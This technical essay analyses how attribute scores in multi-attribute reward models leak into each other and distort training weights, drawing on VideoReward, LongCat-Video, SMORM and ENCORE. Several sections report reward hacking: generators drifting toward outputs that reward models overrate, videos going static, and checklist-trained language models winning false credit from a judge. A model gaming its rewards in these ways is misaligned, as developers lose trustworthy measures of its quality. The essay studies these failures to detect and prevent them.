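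Filtering is more vulnerable to leakage. Suppose the clips for two prompts have the same distribution of real visual quality, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer keeps those that score at least 4. With clean scores, 16% of the clips for each prompt pass. If one prompt adds 0.2 to every score and the other subtracts 0.2, 27% pass for the first and 8% for the second. The filtered data contain more than three times as many clips for one prompt as for the other, and the imbalance carries over to a model trained on them. Interaction leakage also lets through duller clips that happen to match their prompts.

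A developer who watches for exploitation during training will see only interaction leakage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common procedure in which two judges grade the model's answers every 20 training steps. One judge supplies the rewards, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's stall or fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the first judge. Offset leakage can't make the two curves diverge because, on a fixed set of test prompts, it averages out to a constant that shifts a judge's whole curve equally. Interaction leakage can widen the gap because the model gradually learns to produce the outputs that the leakage favours.

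### How a leak changes the weights

Say that a developer gives visual quality v, motion quality m and text alignment t equal weights, and that 0.3 of alignment leaks into each of the other two scores. The total is then

$$R = \tfrac13(v + 0.3t) + \tfrac13(m + 0.3t) + \tfrac13 t = 0.33\,v + 0.33\,m + 0.53\,t$$

The three coefficients add up to 1.2, so alignment has 0.53/1.2, or 44%, of the total weight instead of the 33% the developer intended. If the attributes vary independently and by the same amount among the clips for a prompt, alignment accounts for 56% of the variance in the total score, compared with a third under equal weights.

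In general, if score k contains an amount a_kj of attribute j, the effective weight of attribute j is

$$w_j^{\text{eff}} = w_j + \sum_{k\neq j} a_{kj}\, w_k$$

The same leak distorts some choices of weights much more than others:

| Weights set for visual, motion, alignment | Effective weights | Alignment's intended share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.86 | 80% | 81% |
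| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.53 | 33% | 44% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.44 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.30 | 0% | 23% |

The last row shows the most serious case, because the user has switched alignment off and it still makes up nearly a quarter of the total. Such a user might want striking footage and not mind if it strays from the prompt. Suppose one clip is 0.4 points better than another in visual quality, equal in motion and 1 point worse in alignment. It should win by 0.2, but the leak lowers its score by 0.3 relative to the other clip, so it loses by 0.1. A weight of −0.3 on alignment would restore the user's choice, but few users would think of setting a negative weight, and they would need to know the size of the leak. A single correction also fails if the leak varies from prompt to prompt.

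When GRPO normalizes each attribute's scores separately before adding them up, the leak's effect varies from prompt to prompt. If the clips for one prompt have equal visual and motion quality, all the variation in those two scores comes from the leak. After normalization, their advantages follow alignment at full strength, even if the user gave alignment no weight. If the clips differ widely in sharpness, the same leak has little effect. LongCat-Video also normalizes each reward separately, but it divides by the largest spread in the batch, which dampens the effect.

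Weight changes of this kind can substantially alter the trained model. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weighting criteria by importance raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 40.87% over the untrained model, while equal weights raised it by 14.12%. That reweighting was deliberate and meant to help, so the result gives an idea of how sensitive training is to the weights, but not of how much harm a leak does.

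A developer can check whether the weights work by raising each one in turn. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) tried this on a model that calls software functions, with rewards for correctness, format and length of reasoning. Each of the three measures was highest when its own weight was raised to 0.55. But passing this check doesn't rule out leakage. In the table above, raising alignment's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 still increases its actual share from 35% to 81%. Setting a weight to zero is a harder test.

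*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) avoids weighted sums by training on one criterion at a time. It argues that a judge that compares two answers overall dilutes each criterion with all the others, and that for K equally weighted criteria the dilution is of order 1/K² for each. Comparing the answers on a single criterion removes the dilution only if the judge ignores everything else. If alignment leaks into a verdict on fluency, some of the dilution returns, even though the verdict is still labeled as fluency.

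### VideoReward under different weights

In a steering experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weights. The table gives the share of prompts for which the steered video scored higher than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Weights for visual, motion, alignment | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
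| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

The weights gave users control. Lowering the alignment weight from 0.8 to 0.6, with the others fixed, cut the alignment win rate by 7.6 points and raised the other two win rates. When alignment had no weight, it fell far below the original model's level. If alignment had leaked strongly into the visual and motion rewards, they would have helped to maintain it, so any such leak was evidently too weak to offset the real conflict between the goals. The goals probably conflict in part because simple scenes are easier to render cleanly than the scenes people ask for.

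This did not test VideoReward's protected tokens, however, because VideoReward was only used to score the results. Steering requires a reward for half-finished, noisy video, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, smaller reward model on top of the video generator's early layers. This model receives the prompt along with the video, and nothing prevents the prompt from affecting its visual and motion scores.

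In the first row, visual quality improved in 60.6% of cases although it had no weight. VideoReward's visual score can't depend on the prompt, so the videos themselves must have changed. Either the smaller model's alignment score is also higher for sharp pictures, which would be a halo effect, or videos that match their prompts do look better.

### High scores with separate tokens

VideoReward did supply the rewards when Liu and colleagues trained the generator. They used it to relabel their pairs, adding the three scores with equal weights and treating the clip with the higher total as the winner. They then compared several training methods, including two versions of Flow-DPO, which adapts DPO to generators that turn noise into video step by step. These are the win rates against the original model on one set of prompts:

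| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the winning clips | 61.27% | 76.13% | 46.35% |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59.05% | 69.70% | 48.35% |
| Flow-DPO, penalty varying with noise | 88.44% | 91.23% | 28.14% |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 90.95% | 81.01% | 68.26% |

The two Flow-DPO versions used the same reward, weights and pairs, and differed only in the penalty for drifting from the original model. Deriving the penalty directly gives β(1 − t)², where t is the noise level. This falls to a quarter of its full value at t = 0.5 and a hundredth at t = 0.9, so the model can change almost freely in the noisiest steps. Keeping the penalty constant raised the alignment win rate from 28% to 68%.

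Liu and colleagues call the first version's behaviour reward hacking, and results on VBench, which doesn't use VideoReward, support that description. The original model scored 84.37 for quality on VBench. The first version, with the varying penalty, scored 81.52, even though VideoReward rated its visual quality higher for 88% of VBench's prompts. The constant-penalty version scored 84.19.

Context leakage can't explain this failure, because VideoReward's visual and motion tokens come before the prompt. A score without leakage can still misjudge quality, and a weighted sum lets large gains on two attributes offset a loss on the third. Leakage might even have softened the fall in alignment by raising alignment's effective weight to 44%. A developer who wants that protection can raise the weight explicitly.

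It is also hard to infer the weights used in training from the trained model's results. When Liu and colleagues trained on alignment alone, with the constant penalty, alignment improved for 65.49% of the prompts in the same set. When alignment had a weight of only one third, it improved for 68.26%. On a harder set of prompts, training on alignment alone did better, with 84.51% improving compared with 73.24%. An attribute's gains in training therefore can't be used to tell how much it leaked into the other scores, unless there is a comparison run that differs only in the leak.

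Even with the better penalty, training for too long made the videos much worse. Liu and colleagues limited the damage by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole generator. They warn that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to videos that people find clearly worse. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter generator Wan2.1 with GRPO and similarly found that VideoReward often reduced movement that was already weak, for instance in a fight scene. Its own reward model, which adapts its criteria to the prompt, raised VBench's measure of movement from 58.6 to 70.8. This is some evidence for letting the evaluator see the context, at least when scoring motion, because a fight scene needs more movement than a still life.

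Models can also exploit written criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained language models on weighted checklists and had two judges decide whether the models' answers met the physicians' criteria. Before training, Doubao-lite judged 27.5% of the criteria to be met when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that they were not. After training, this share rose to between 44% and 46%.

### Several rewards at LongCat-Video

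Meituan's team ran into hacking when they trained LongCat-Video on a single reward. HPSv3, their measure of visual quality, scores still frames, and a generator trained on it alone drifted towards static video. This makes sense, since a motionless clip has no motion blur to spoil its frames. The team's remedy was to train on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment together. The advantages for each reward are weighted and added:

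$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, A_{k,i}$$

A clip that scores higher on HPSv3 because it is still now scores lower on motion, and the team reports that balancing the rewards prevents the model from hacking any single one. All three rewards rose together during training. The team supports this claim with the reward curves and some example videos, but reports no measurements of how still the videos became under each arrangement.

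The remedy works only to the extent that the rewards make different mistakes. Suppose freezing a clip raises its visual score by 1 point and lowers its real motion quality by 1. With equal weights the changes cancel, and training doesn't favour stillness. If 0.3 points of the visual gain leak into the motion score, that score falls by only 0.7, so freezing the clip raises the combined score and training favours it again. This leak is a halo effect between two properties of the clip, so withholding the prompt wouldn't stop it. LongCat-Video addresses one form of it by using greyscale clips to hide attractive colours from the motion model.

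Using several rewards does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) lists shortcuts under combined objectives as a recurring failure of this kind of training. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adjust video models after pretraining, also notes that stability and expressiveness trade off against each other and that learned evaluators can introduce their own biases.

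### The case for coupling the scores

Other researchers argue that an overall score and attribute scores should share as much as possible. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SMORM, a reward model with two heads on the shared last-token vector f(x,y). One head learns an overall score from pairwise preferences, and the other learns attribute scores, such as helpfulness and verbosity, from numerical ratings. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both losses affect the shared vector.

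The SMORM paper tested its method against reward hacking by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from a different source than the reward model's data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on far more preferences stood in for human judgment. During reinforcement learning with ODIN, which separates only length from quality, the policy's score from this larger model fell. Two separately trained reward models, one for overall preference and one for attributes, did better when combined. But that pair did worse than an ordinary single-score model in best-of-n selection, with up to 405 candidates per prompt, because the attribute model was weak. SMORM outperformed all of them in both settings, and its overall head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores.

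Coupling helped the attribute head even more. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the smaller of two training sets, the average attribute score was higher for the better answer on RewardBench 79.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the attribute head was trained alone.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If r_s is the overall score and r_m is the average attribute score, then for every prompt and response

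$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where c and ε are constants and neither is negative. The theorem makes three assumptions. The vectors have a limited length, and they vary in every direction, so that each head's best weights are unique. The attribute ratings, added together, must also correlate positively with overall preference, or at least not negatively.

All of this is compatible with context independence, because the theorem constrains only the average attribute score, and any single attribute's score can stay the same when the prompt changes. Let the attributes be visual quality v and alignment t, and let the overall score be v + t. The average attribute score is then half the overall score, so the inequality holds with c = 0.5 and ε = 0. If a new prompt lowers alignment by 3, the overall score falls by 3, the average falls by 1.5, and v does not change.

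The theorem is also weaker than it may seem. Because the vectors have limited length, both scores are bounded, so the inequality holds for any c if ε is large enough. The theorem doesn't show that ε is small. A higher overall score raises the lower bound on the average attribute score, but the average itself can still fall.

A second theorem states that joint training lowers the expected squared error of both heads when there is plenty of data. The proof compares how much the estimates vary across training samples, and assumes that one set of transformer parameters is right for both heads. Leakage from the halo effect in the labels is a consistent bias, so reducing this variation makes the model reproduce the bias more closely rather than removing it.

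SMORM's heads take as input a vector that mixes prompt and response, and preference training pushes that vector towards representing overall quality, which depends on the prompt. RewardBench counts the attribute scores as correct when their average agrees with an overall preference, so accuracy could rise even if every head drifted towards overall quality and stopped measuring its own attribute. Swapping the prompts and checking each head separately would show whether that happened.

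Leakage between SMORM's attribute heads may do no harm to a developer who needs one robust overall reward, because training can use the overall head alone. A developer who wants to adjust the attribute weights needs scores that don't leak into each other. One model can meet both needs, because attribute heads can share a transformer without reading from the same vector. VideoReward trains one transformer on all three attributes but computes the visual and motion scores before the prompt appears in the input.

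### Giving less weight to unreliable heads

If some heads are unreliable, a developer could reduce their influence on the total. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do this using the entropy of each head's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values. A head that always gives the same rating has zero entropy, and one that uses every rating equally often has the maximum. The weights are

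$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where H_k is the entropy of head k and τ, normally 2, sets how strongly entropy counts. No extra training is necessary.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), Llama 3 70B rated about 70,000 pairs of chatbot answers on ten safety rules. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often its ratings agreed with people's preferences (correlation −0.93). On RewardBench's safety tasks, the entropy weights reached 88.5% accuracy, versus 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one task, on questions a chatbot should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

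Entropy is a questionable measure of reliability outside safety ratings. These cluster near the top when most answers are harmless, so a wide spread may well signal confusion. But visual quality varies, and if clips are spread evenly over five quality levels, a head that scores them all correctly has the maximum entropy of 1.61. A head that gives every clip a 3 then gets 2.2 times as much weight as the correct one. The researchers consider constant ratings unlikely in practice. Their theorem that a high-entropy rule gets almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training also requires a stronger condition than high entropy, that the rule doesn't rate better answers higher than worse ones.

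Entropy doesn't detect leakage either. A visual-quality score that contains some alignment may predict people's overall preferences better than a clean one, so choosing weights by accuracy could favour the leaking head. Reducing that head's weight wouldn't remove the leak from its score. If the score is v + 0.3t, halving its weight halves the influence of both visual quality (v) and the leaked alignment (t). The method's tests measured only the reward model's accuracy, so its effect on a trained model is unknown.

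### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the same model trained on leaking and non-leaking versions of the same scores. The claim that leakage damages training therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on indirect evidence.

Several studies come close to measuring how leakage affects a model trained on the scores. Liu and colleagues compared shared and separate score tokens, but only for accuracy, and trained their generator only on the separate-token version. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared joint and separate verdicts and suggested using its judges in reward training, but didn't train a model on either kind of verdict. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) trained models to compare ways of combining criterion scores, but deliberately gave every method the same scores from the same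 judge, so any leakage is the same in all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained some models on one holistic score and others on weighted criteria, which changes the whole structure of the reward along with any leakage.

A direct experiment would need three training runs with the same generator, prompts and method. The first would use VideoReward as it is. The second would use a version of VideoReward retrained with all three score tokens after the prompt, and the developer would swap prompts to measure how much alignment enters the visual and motion scores. The third would use the original scores with a higher weight on alignment, chosen to match the average leak. People who hadn't seen the prompts would then rate the videos' visual and motion quality, and others would rate alignment.

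If the second and third runs gave similar videos, the leak would be equivalent to a hidden change of weights, and a developer could correct it by adjusting them. If the second run gave worse videos than the third, the leak's variation from prompt to prompt would be making the videos worse, and no fixed weights could correct that. Repeating the runs with alignment's weight set to zero would test the loss of control directly. The compute needed should be manageable, since Liu and colleagues' generator has only a billion parameters and they fine-tuned it for one pass through the data on 16 GPUs.
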